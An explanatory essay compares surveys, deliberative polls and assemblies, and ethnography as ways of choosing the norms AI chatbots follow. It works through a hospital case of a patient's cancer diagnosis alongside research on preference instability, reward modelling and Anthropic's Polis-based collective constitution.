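# Surveys, deliberative assemblies and ethnography as ways of deciding what norms AI should follow

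## Three ways of asking people how AI should behave

A company that builds an AI chatbot has to decide which requests the chatbot should refuse, whether it should volunteer bad news, and when it may take a side in an argument. Company staff make most of these decisions, but since 2023 some developers have also asked the public for help. There is more than one way to ask. A survey records what people say they prefer. A deliberative poll or a citizens' assembly gives people information and time to argue before they answer. Anthropologists who practise ethnography spend months among people and work out from their behaviour which rules they live by.

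A single case makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a hospital gives patients a chatbot that explains test results. A man in his seventies pastes in a scan report and asks what it means. The report shows pancreatic cancer that has spread to his liver. His daughter has already asked the ward staff to let the family break the news. Should the chatbot tell him, or leave that to the family?

### Where a chatbot's norms come from today

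A norm here is a rule about how an AI system should behave in a kind of situation. Developers now write down many of their norms, and OpenAI has published its own in a document called the Model Spec since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document has a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, and a larger set of defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. For example, a hard rule forbids the model from helping a user make a bomb, but a user who wants to be roasted can set aside the default against abuse. In October 2026 the company regrouped its guidance around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

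Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. In January 2026 it announced the current version, which it described as the "final authority" on how its model Claude should behave, and all other training and instructions have to be consistent with it. The previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, but the new one explains its reasons at length because Anthropic thinks a model that has learned the reasons will cope better with situations nobody foresaw. It keeps fixed prohibitions for a few high-stakes matters such as biological weapons, and the company may add narrower guidelines on subjects like medical advice. In September 2026 Microsoft unveiled a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

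Values this general do not settle the man's case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, remarks that few people would disagree with OpenAI's five values and that they often conflict. Honesty favours telling him. Care, as OpenAI explains it, includes following relevant social and professional norms, which might favour waiting for the family, but that depends on whose norms count and on somebody knowing what they are. OpenAI also wants its models to be polite without telling white lies that work against the user's interest. This presumably rules out telling the man his scan is fine, but it leaves open whether the chatbot should explain the scan or suggest that he go through it with his doctor and his daughter.

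A document affects a model's behaviour only through training, and much of that training relies on ratings. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect two answers to a prompt from a model, and a person, or sometimes another model, picks the one that better fits the researchers' criterion, such as helpfulness. From many such picks, the researchers typically build a reward function, a formula that predicts which answer a rater would favour, and they adjust the model until its answers score highly. Anthropic also uses Claude to rank possible responses in light of the constitution. When people do the rating, the model is fitted to the preferences of those particular people. In a 2022 paper that Smart and colleagues quote, OpenAI's researchers wrote that their method had fitted the language model GPT-3 to the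 preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". A rater comparing a frank answer to the man's question with a gentle deflection would pick one, and the rating would not record why.

OpenAI admits that even after training, its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

Both the document and the ratings depend on employees' judgement. At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Spec or propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. At Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helped write the constitution, which he discusses in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), and the company sought comments from outside experts. OpenAI argues that people must still make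 these decisions as models become more intelligent. Its reasoning is that intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgements, which more intelligence does not settle. This is a good argument that somebody has to decide, but not that OpenAI's employees should be the ones to do it.

The public has had a smaller part. OpenAI credits feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" with many changes to the Spec, and Constantin notes that OpenAI has asked people where they disagree with the new version. Microsoft AI opened a consultation on its own draft with *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Open invitations like these tend to reach people who already follow AI companies' announcements. Two exercises, a public constitution at Anthropic and a public input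 exercise at OpenAI, recruited participants instead.

### Norms, values and preferences

Anyone who asks the public how AI should behave needs to distinguish between values, norms and stated preferences. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) takes its definitions from social science. Values are fairly abstract goals or priorities, such as equality, that people hold across situations. Norms are expectations about proper conduct in a particular role or setting, such as disclosing one's sources, and people maintain them by teaching them and punishing breaches. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) write in *Desired behaviors* that norms "embody and operationalize values". A stated preference is narrower than either a value or a norm. It is what a person says they would choose when a researcher asks.

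In the hospital case, "explain the scan to the patient if he asks" is a norm for the chatbot. Honesty and a family's duty to protect its father are values. "I would want to know" is a stated preference.

Two daughters can both care about honesty and kindness and still want opposite norms for telling a patient bad news. Two others can agree that he should be told, one because he has a right to his own medical facts and the other because he needs time to put his affairs in order. They would disagree about a patient whose affairs were already in order. Someone who would want to be told bad news directly may also think this a poor rule for everyone else.

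It is also difficult to infer social norms by counting preferences. Dönmez and Falenska point to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who don't. Asking one person alone what they would choose leaves out most of these expectations.

Researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, have mostly overlooked these distinctions. Smart and colleagues audited 94 papers on "value alignment" published between 2016 and 2024 and found no definition or description of values in 79% of them. In 90%, the researchers still treated values as measurable, and in 82% they used preferences as a proxy for them. Only about 3% contained what anthropologists call thick description, an account of conduct that includes the intentions and social meanings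 behind it. In 91%, the researchers did not name a particular group whose values the model should follow, and only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters.

The audit started with four highly cited papers, collected 576 others that cite them, sorted those by citation count and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with values. This sample shows what influential papers do, but it favours older and more famous work and does not represent the whole field. All four starting papers concern training models on human feedback, so papers that cite them are more likely than most to deal with preferences, and this probably accounts for some of the 82%. The 3% figure for thick description is the least reliable, because it represents only about three papers and the auditors agreed on whether a paper was thick or thin only 52.8% of the time, compared with 88.8% for whether it treated values as measurable.

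Still, Dönmez and Falenska reached a similar result with a different method. They searched a large archive of language-technology research by keyword, ignoring citations, and ended up with 281 papers from 2022 to 2025. When their annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align a model to, the most common label was "underspecified". Papers do seem to be vague about what they are aligning models to, though the exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on.

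### Surveys, deliberation and fieldwork

A survey takes the least time of the three methods. The researcher recruits a sample, often a thousand people or more, and each person spends perhaps ten or twenty minutes answering the same questions without talking to the others. The researcher then calculates the percentage who gave each answer, and can break the results down by country, age or religion. In a wiki-survey, participants also write their own statements and vote on one another's. For the man's case, the researcher would describe the scan and the daughter's request, ask participants what the chatbot should do, and report how many chose each answer.

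Deliberation adds learning and argument, and it takes two main forms. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public, commonly a few hundred people, fills in a questionnaire, reads a briefing that sets out the competing arguments, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then fills in the questionnaire again. This usually takes a weekend or less. The poll reports the distribution of opinions before and after, and participants don't have to agree. A citizens' assembly is smaller, often fifty to a hundred and fifty people chosen by lottery, and it meets for several days, sometimes spread over months, to write joint recommendations. Either one would let its members question a cancer doctor, a nurse, and relatives who had kept such a secret before asking them for a rule. Both aim at considered judgement, the view a person holds after learning the relevant facts and weighing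 the opposing arguments.

Ethnography involves far fewer people for far longer. One researcher, or a small team, spends months or years in a setting, watching what people do and interviewing them about it. The result is a written account, with no vote and usually no recommendation. For the diagnosis case, an ethnographer would sit in on consultations on a cancer ward, note who hears what and in which order, and later ask patients, relatives and staff what they thought the silences meant. Someone would then have to turn the account into a norm for a chatbot, and there is no established procedure for doing that.

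### What people value, and what binds them

If one of these methods worked perfectly, OpenAI or the hospital would know exactly what people thought about the man and his scan. That would be evidence of what people value and which norms they accept, but it would leave open a question of authority: why should the answer govern everyone who uses the chatbot, including those who think it is wrong?

The two questions need separate treatment because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. An accurate national survey might show that 70% want the chatbot to speak. That is good evidence of what the country thinks, but it gives the other 30% no particular reason to accept the rule. A citizens' assembly gives them more reason to accept it, because everyone had a chance of being selected and the members had to justify their views. But after four days of expert testimony, its hundred members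 may no longer think as the public does. An ethnographer may understand the families on one ward better than any pollster could, but those families didn't appoint the ethnographer to speak for them.

Schwerzmann and Campolo think the field has treated separate questions as one. In their view, the language of alignment turns a political problem, "who may decide", into an ethical one that engineers then try to solve technically, which keeps it out of democratic debate. This is a little harsh on companies that now publish their rules and invite complaints, though inviting comments doesn't give people any power to decide. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct its models.

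A defender of the companies might answer that most of their norms are only defaults. A rule hardly needs authority over a user who can change it. This answers much of the objection for matters like tone. It works less well for the man at the hospital, who discovers the default only when he is told he is dying, too late to override it. It also leaves open whether his daughter may change the setting on his behalf.

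Four tests follow for any method of asking, and they bear on evidence and authority in different measure.

One question about each method is whether it captures people's considered views. OpenAI addresses the equivalent problem for a single user in a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes. The company wants its model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, but not to treat a prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. The same caution applies to a developer guessing what the public would conclude after more thought. People may have to do that thinking before anyone can know what they would conclude.

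One test of a method is whether it captures tacit norms, the rules that people follow and enforce but do not or cannot state. A doctor may routinely speak to the eldest son first without ever having put this practice into words. A questionnaire will reveal the practice only if whoever wrote the questions already suspected it existed.

A chatbot can apply one default to millions of people, so a norm that suits most families will also be applied to families it doesn't suit. A method for choosing norms may miss a minority's view, which is a problem of evidence, or record it accurately but let the majority override it, which is a problem of authority.

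Participants can manipulate the process by coordinating their answers, and outsiders can do so by sending in bots. The organiser, meaning whoever commissions or runs the process, can also influence the result through the choice of question, briefing materials and rules. For example, the organiser could present the same case as "Should the chatbot hide the truth from a dying man?" or "Should the chatbot respect a family's wish to break the news themselves?"

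## Surveys: what a stated preference measures

Each rating used to train a chatbot is a very short survey, and in a national poll about the man with the scan, more people would answer much the same question. Either way, someone has to turn thousands of choices into an instruction for the model, and that instruction is worth following only if the choices meant something to the people who made them.

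### From answers to a score

Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the man. Reply A tells him frankly that the scan shows cancer that has spread. Reply B suggests he go through the report with his doctor and his daughter. Sixty raters pick A and forty pick B.

Developers usually turn picks like these into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a number, a for reply A and b for reply B, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A is

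P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Only the gap between the two numbers matters, since adding 5 to both leaves the chances the same. The chance of A divided by the chance of B is e^(a−b), so a 60/40 split gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90/10 split gives about 2.2.

Imagine that the raters come from one of two towns. In the divided town, 60% of people always want the frank reply and 40% never do. In the wavering town, each person picks the frank reply 60% of the time, depending on their mood. If a researcher asks each person once, both towns produce a 60/40 split and a score gap of 0.41, so nobody could tell from the score which town the raters came from.

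But the chatbot ought to behave differently in the two towns. In the divided town, it would make sense to find out which kind of person is asking. That would achieve little in the wavering town, where people might need more information or more time. Training on the score instead pushes the model towards the frank reply in both towns.

Asking everyone a second time would show which town is which. In the divided town, all the residents would repeat their first answer. In the wavering town, each person would have only a 52% chance of doing so (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But developers rarely show the same pair to the same rater twice.

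Researchers interpret the formula in both ways. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the usual justification, that people are noisy and inconsistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) instead attributes the randomness to which rater the researchers happened to sample. Siththaranjan and colleagues group both sources of randomness under "hidden context", meaning anything that influenced an answer but is missing from the training data. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its customers are well off and prefer not to read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal.

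They also proved that, when hidden context is present and every pair of replies comes up equally often, the trained scores rank replies by Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins. Suppose there is a third reply, C, in which the chatbot asks the man how much he wants to know, and that 55 raters rank the replies A, C, B while the other 45 rank them C, B, A. The frank reply, A, beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so its average is 55%. Reply C gets 45% against A but 100% against B, for an average of 72.5%. C therefore ranks first, although a majority prefers A to it.

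This may be a good outcome, because nobody ranks C last. But if the researcher had left out reply B, the frank reply would have won. Whoever chooses the replies can therefore affect which one wins, even if respondents' preferences stay the same.

The formula gives a small gap when the public is divided and a large one when it is united, but reward models often lose this distinction. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of replies. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Standard reward models trained on this data gave the winning reply a similar lead whether or not the raters had agreed. Developers commonly take a majority vote before training, which makes a three-to-one split look the same as a unanimous result, but the problem remained when the researchers trained on every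 individual rating. Most of the disagreements were over things like length, formatting and ambiguous requests, and raters who disagree about these are unlikely to agree on harder questions, such as how to tell someone he is dying.

### OpenAI's survey of a thousand people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to check the Model Spec against public preferences. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language.

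OpenAI had a model write prompts on subjects where the right behaviour was debatable, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, or how a manager could legally avoid hiring women. Each prompt came with four responses based on different views of what makes a good answer. Participants, who did not read the Spec, ranked the four responses and explained their ranking. They also rated a list of criteria for a good response and could add their own. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts.

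*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, surveyed a thousand people, but they did not all answer the same questions. The cleaned data covered 986 prompts, with an average of about 17 participants each. If 60% of 17 people prefer one response, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points either way. The results can support some conclusions about broad kinds of prompt, but very few about any single prompt.

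To compare participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI instructed a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, to read the Spec and rank the same four responses by it. The main results used GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker. On average, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. It was lower mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

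OpenAI's 80% figure measures agreement between the participants and one model's interpretation of the Spec, not the share of the Spec that the public endorses. The company is open about this difficulty. The Spec leaves a lot unsaid. Under the Spec, for instance, the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and two careful readers could rank the same four responses differently on that basis. A different ranking model might therefore have produced a different percentage.

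There is also some circularity, because the ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences. OpenAI says this probably affects how it interprets the Spec. The ranker may have favoured some responses simply because people like them. Running it again without the Spec, or with a deliberately bad one, could test this. If agreement fell only from 80% to 75%, most of the original figure would not have depended on OpenAI's rules.

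The participants' task was also narrower than writing a norm. OpenAI admits that they "judged behavior differences in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". Its example is erotica, which participants could approve of without thinking about children's safety or users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Similarly, a participant in the hospital case could prefer the frank reply without considering the effect on thousands of patients who read such replies alone at night. OpenAI concludes that people would need more context and more time to deliberate.

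OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals for the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. The automated version handles more people, but any quirk in the ranker's interpretation directly affects the proposals. OpenAI adopted only some of the proposals.

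The criteria that participants rated and wrote are more informative than the rankings because they record reasons. Hitzig and colleagues collected about 15,000 of them, each rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Some contradict each other. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the Islamic context. The researchers then tested whether scores based on the criteria could predict how people would rank new responses. For a typical pair, the individual preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

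For that test, 685 of the original participants came back and compared rewritten responses to prompts they had already judged. Because the responses had changed, the test didn't measure whether participants still agreed with their earlier rankings.

### When people use the same word

Large surveys of this kind date back to at least 2016, when the Moral Machine website began asking visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected tens of millions of decisions, showing that a huge number of people will answer moral questions about machines, but it recorded only which of two outcomes they chose. PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, surveyed 1,500 English-speaking online workers about chatbots. It asked them to describe in their own words how an AI should behave, and had them talk to several models and rate the answers.

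In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) went back to those 1,500 descriptions. One researcher sorted them by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, with 49% of participants asking for it, and no other value reached a quarter.

People meant different things by this, so it is a less clear mandate for truthful AI than it looks. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, and some wanted claims backed by expert consensus. A smaller group wanted peer-reviewed science. Others wanted truths that are unpopular or that "political correctness" would suppress. On a question about vaccines, these groups would be asking for quite different answers.

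The hospital would face the same problem. If 90% of the public said that a medical chatbot should be truthful, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the chatbot should explain the scan in full or say that a pasted report is not enough to be sure of a diagnosis. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) argue in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* that answers to general questionnaires about national values are also a poor guide to what people want from a particular AI system.

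The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a second person, who independently sorted a tenth of the PRISM answers, agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The answers were also short, about 40 words on average, and people may not mention what they take for granted. Nobody mentioned democracy, for example, but participants may still care about it. The variety of meanings is better supported than the percentages because it appears in the participants' own words.

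### Saying and choosing

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked whether people acted on what they said they wanted. In a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, they found 12 in which the AI had made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most errors.

Two cases are limited evidence, but they illustrate a familiar problem that economists call hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do and what they actually do. It is best known from questions about money, where people tend to name a higher price in a survey than they will actually pay. Questions about a cancer diagnosis seem at least as vulnerable. A healthy forty-year-old who tells a pollster "I would want to know" is guessing how they would feel if they were frightened, and they may want something else when that happens.

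The PRISM users show why it would be a mistake for developers to ignore what people say and look only at what they choose. Someone who asks for accuracy and then picks an inaccurate answer probably missed the errors, rather than secretly wanting to be misinformed. In this case, the stated preference is the better guide to what the person values, and a model trained on the choice would learn to make convincing mistakes. The gap between the two measurements shows that at least one is wrong, but developers need other evidence to work out which.

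### Opinions made up on the spot

Both measurements depend on people having a preference to find. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), doubted that they do. In the interviews he analyzed, the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many changed sides from one interview to the next.

Converse tested the extreme assumption that everyone either holds a view that never changes or answers at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been answering at random, and their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 one. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, the data fitted this pattern well. Researchers came to call such answers non-attitudes. People give them because an interviewer has asked and it feels rude or embarrassing to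 have nothing to say.

Others thought he had gone too far. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, published a decade later, analysed the same interviews and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had real attitudes on public policy. It argued that someone can hold an attitude and still answer differently at different times. For example, a person who mildly favours telling patients the truth might agree with a blunt statement of that view one year and hesitate over it the next. The dispute is partly about how much of the variation comes from the person and how much from the question.

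Wording makes a difference as well. People choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Adding a "don't know" option can change the results of a survey dramatically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review this research and argue that it applies to the ratings that developers use for training. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for that kind of training.)

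The researchers looked for people in PRISM who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 57% of these as non-attitudes.

The 57% is a share of cases the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most ratings reflect no real preference. People probably also have no settled view about "Hi there!", and someone who rates greetings at random could still have firm convictions about telling the dying the truth. When the exchanges did involve values, Ghafouri and colleagues mostly classed the inconsistencies as constructed preferences, which are opinions people form on the spot from whatever strikes them at the time. For instance, the same person scored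 a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

Their test of wording used a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful various requests were from 0 to 100. When someone rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded version. However, the dataset had only three equivalent pairs, and a layperson might not have recognised that the technical wording described the same thing.

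### Ten sessions of the same kidney question

A better way to find out how settled people's moral answers are is to ask them exactly the same question many times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asking which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a decision that hospitals face.

The researchers ran two studies with participants from an online recruitment site, 30 in one and 82 in the other. Over two weeks, participants could take part in up to ten sessions, each with 60 pairs of fictional patients. Each description gave details such as how many years of life the patient would gain, how long they had waited, and whether anyone depended on them. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of the details to make these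 pairs harder to recognise. They also included pairs in which a transplant would shorten one patient's life, to catch inattentive participants. Many people dropped out, and the results cover the 19 and 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions.

Three of the repeated pairs in each study were easy, with over 99% of answers favouring the same patient, and people almost never changed their minds on them. On the controversial pairs, people departed from their usual choice about 10 to 18% of the time, according to the paper's summary. The figures for the individual pairs that did divide participants range from 10 to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study chose the same patient every time in each of the six pairs.

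One of the controversial pairs is close to the example of the two towns. One patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney. The other would gain 20 years, had waited seven, and would be able to work longer hours afterwards. The first patient got 63% of the choices. If everyone had been wavering, participants would have stuck to their own more common choice only about 64% of the time, but they stuck to it 86% of the time. So most of the split came from disagreement between participants and a smaller part from indecision, which the Bradley–Terry score for the pair would not show.

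Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On all three controversial pairs in the larger study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, which suggests they were struggling with the decision. Boerstler and colleagues also used each participant's other answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each detail, and then used those weights to estimate how close a call each pair was for them. People switched more often when the call was closer.

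This is a problem for anyone training an AI. Easy cases reveal little about how a person weighs one consideration against another, because almost any set of weights gives the same answer. Hard cases reveal more, but people's answers to them are the least reliable. Some participants may also have had no preference between the two patients.

The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and compared the models' decisions across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, compared with about 74% for models of different people. By this measure, people agreed with themselves across sessions only slightly more than they agreed with others. But the comparison exaggerates how inconsistent people are, since even models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed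 only about 88% of the time.

The participants were few, mostly American, and had nothing at stake. A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), got similar results. The 404 people it analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6 and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

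Keswani and colleagues also asked what the changes meant. Some participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have been working out what mattered most to them, in which case the later answers are better. In the hospital case, someone might switch from "tell him" to "ask him first" because they learned something from talking to a nurse, or only because it is late on a Friday. The record of choices looks the same either way, so a researcher would have to ask why they switched.

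### What survey researchers can say in reply

A survey researcher could accept all of this and still defend the method, because most surveys aim to describe a population rather than any one person in it, and the total can stay stable while individuals waver. Suppose that 60% of a country really favours the frank reply, and that on any given day 14% of people on each side give the opposite answer by mistake or on a whim. The survey will show 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 57%, in favour. Repeating it next month will give about the same result, even though many people will have changed their answers. Both results slightly understate the majority but still show that there is one.

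Repeating questions also lets the researcher measure the noise and correct for it. Once she knows that 14% of answers are slips, she can work backwards from 57% to 60%. A cheaper way to spot unstable answers is to ask how strongly people prefer the answer they chose, which adds almost nothing to the cost of a survey. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked a tiny sample of ten people to compare the same chatbot responses again after three days. Choices that people had marked as "slightly better" were unreliable, so the paper tested its models only on the "much better" ones.

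The correction works only if people err equally often in both directions. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that they may not. In the data on harmful requests, the less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of this could be an artefact of the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer can't assume the errors will cancel out.

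Repeating a question also won't reveal whether raters understand it differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will answer consistently, but will be answering a different question from a rater who takes it to mean "informative". Collecting written reasons, as OpenAI did, is a better way to catch this.

Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is enough when people are likely to have clear preferences, or when an occasional wrong answer does little harm. Much of what a chatbot does meets one of these conditions. A company choosing between bullet points and paragraphs doesn't need to survey the same people ten times, but a hospital deciding what to tell dying patients probably should.

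The strongest argument for surveys is how many people they can reach. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, whose preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 leading language models. No assembly or ethnographer could have established that. To learn whether older and younger patients differ in their views on hearing bad news from a chatbot, or whether regions differ, the hospital would need hundreds of answers to the same question from each group, so OpenAI's 17 people per prompt would not be enough.

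## Collective constitutions: voting on rules that others wrote

In OpenAI's survey, the public ranked responses that a model had written. Two years earlier, Anthropic had let the public help write the rules for a chatbot. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organises public input on AI, it collected rules from about a thousand Americans and trained a model on the ones they agreed on. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they believe this was the first language model trained on rules collected from the public.

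They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model on written principles. Instead of human raters, a grader model judges responses by a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The principles are in plain English, so people with no technical knowledge can propose them.

### A thousand Americans and 1,127 statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. Its tools did not track race, so the researchers could not balance the sample on it. To screen for familiarity with AI, they required participants to say that they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news articles about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted spam and off-topic statements.

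Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people who had heard of ChatGPT did not qualify if they hadn't talked about it that month. The participants were Americans who were already paying attention to AI, and they may want different things from a chatbot than everyone else does.

The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants saw one short statement at a time, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers had written 21 seed statements because people in the pilots had been unsure what to write.

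Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, although Huang and colleagues give the average as 34. Moderators at the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and rules that this kind of training could not implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements, so the average participant voted on at most about one in seven of them.

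### How Polis works

The voting ran on a modified version of Polis, open-source software that governments, activists and researchers have used for more than a decade. The 2021 paper *Polis*, by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, explains how the software works.

Polis builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as +1, a "disagree" as −1 and a pass as 0. Nearly everyone leaves some statements without a vote, and Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal components analysis to find the directions along which participants differ most, and uses the top two to plot everyone on a map, where people who voted alike appear close together.

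To find groups on the map, Polis then uses an algorithm called k-means, which divides the points into a chosen number of clusters so that each person is nearer to the centre of their own cluster than to any other centre. Polis tries two, three, four and five clusters and keeps whichever number gives the tightest and best-separated clusters, so it cannot find just one group or more than five. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, says in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to find groups, and that k-means is old and limited but easy to interpret.

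The best-known Polis conversation, held in Taiwan in 2015, was about how to regulate Uber. Polis dropped people who had voted fewer than seven times, and the remaining 1,238 participants split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. The two directions on the map accounted for 22% and about 6% of the variation in votes, so the map left out more than 70% of it. Even so, the votes showed that both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance for their passengers.

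Polis then gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which is the share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together:

score = (share of group 1 agreeing) × (share of group 2 agreeing) × …

Polis estimates each share as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), so a statement that nobody in a group has voted on starts at one half. Passes count towards "all votes", so passing on a statement when unsure lowers its score as much as disagreeing with it.

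Suppose group A contains 80% of the participants and group B contains 20%. In group A, 95% agree with the statement "The AI should explain any medical report in full", but only 40% of group B do. Its overall support is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40%, or 84%, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A second statement, "The AI should ask patients how much they want to know", has the support of 85% of group A and 86% of group B. Its overall support is almost the same, at 85%, but its score is 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.73.

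Anthropic's participants also fell into two groups, and the lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution had a score of 0.723. By that standard, only the second of the two statements would become a rule.

### Whom the score protects

Even if everyone in group A agreed with a statement, 72.3% of group B would still have to agree. Each group therefore has something close to a veto, since a little over a quarter of its members can block a statement.

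*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. This seems unfair, since the score is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. But the objection is right about people who don't form a group on the map, because the score doesn't protect them.

Suppose 5% of participants come from families in which relatives hear a bad diagnosis first. They vote like everyone else on nearly all the other statements, so Polis spreads them evenly across the two groups. They all reject "The AI should always tell a patient the truth directly", while 90% of the other participants accept it. Support in each group is 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, and the score is 0.855 × 0.855 = 0.73. The rule passes, although everyone from these families voted against it. If Polis had treated them as a separate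 group, the score would have been close to zero.

Nobody can check whether this happened to a racial minority in 2023, because the researchers had no data on race. They also chose not to break down the votes by the characteristics they did have, because they were worried about privacy and didn't want to claim that the results represented particular demographics.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90% of every group agrees with scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.59 if there are five, so statements with the same level of agreement could pass in one conversation and fail in another.

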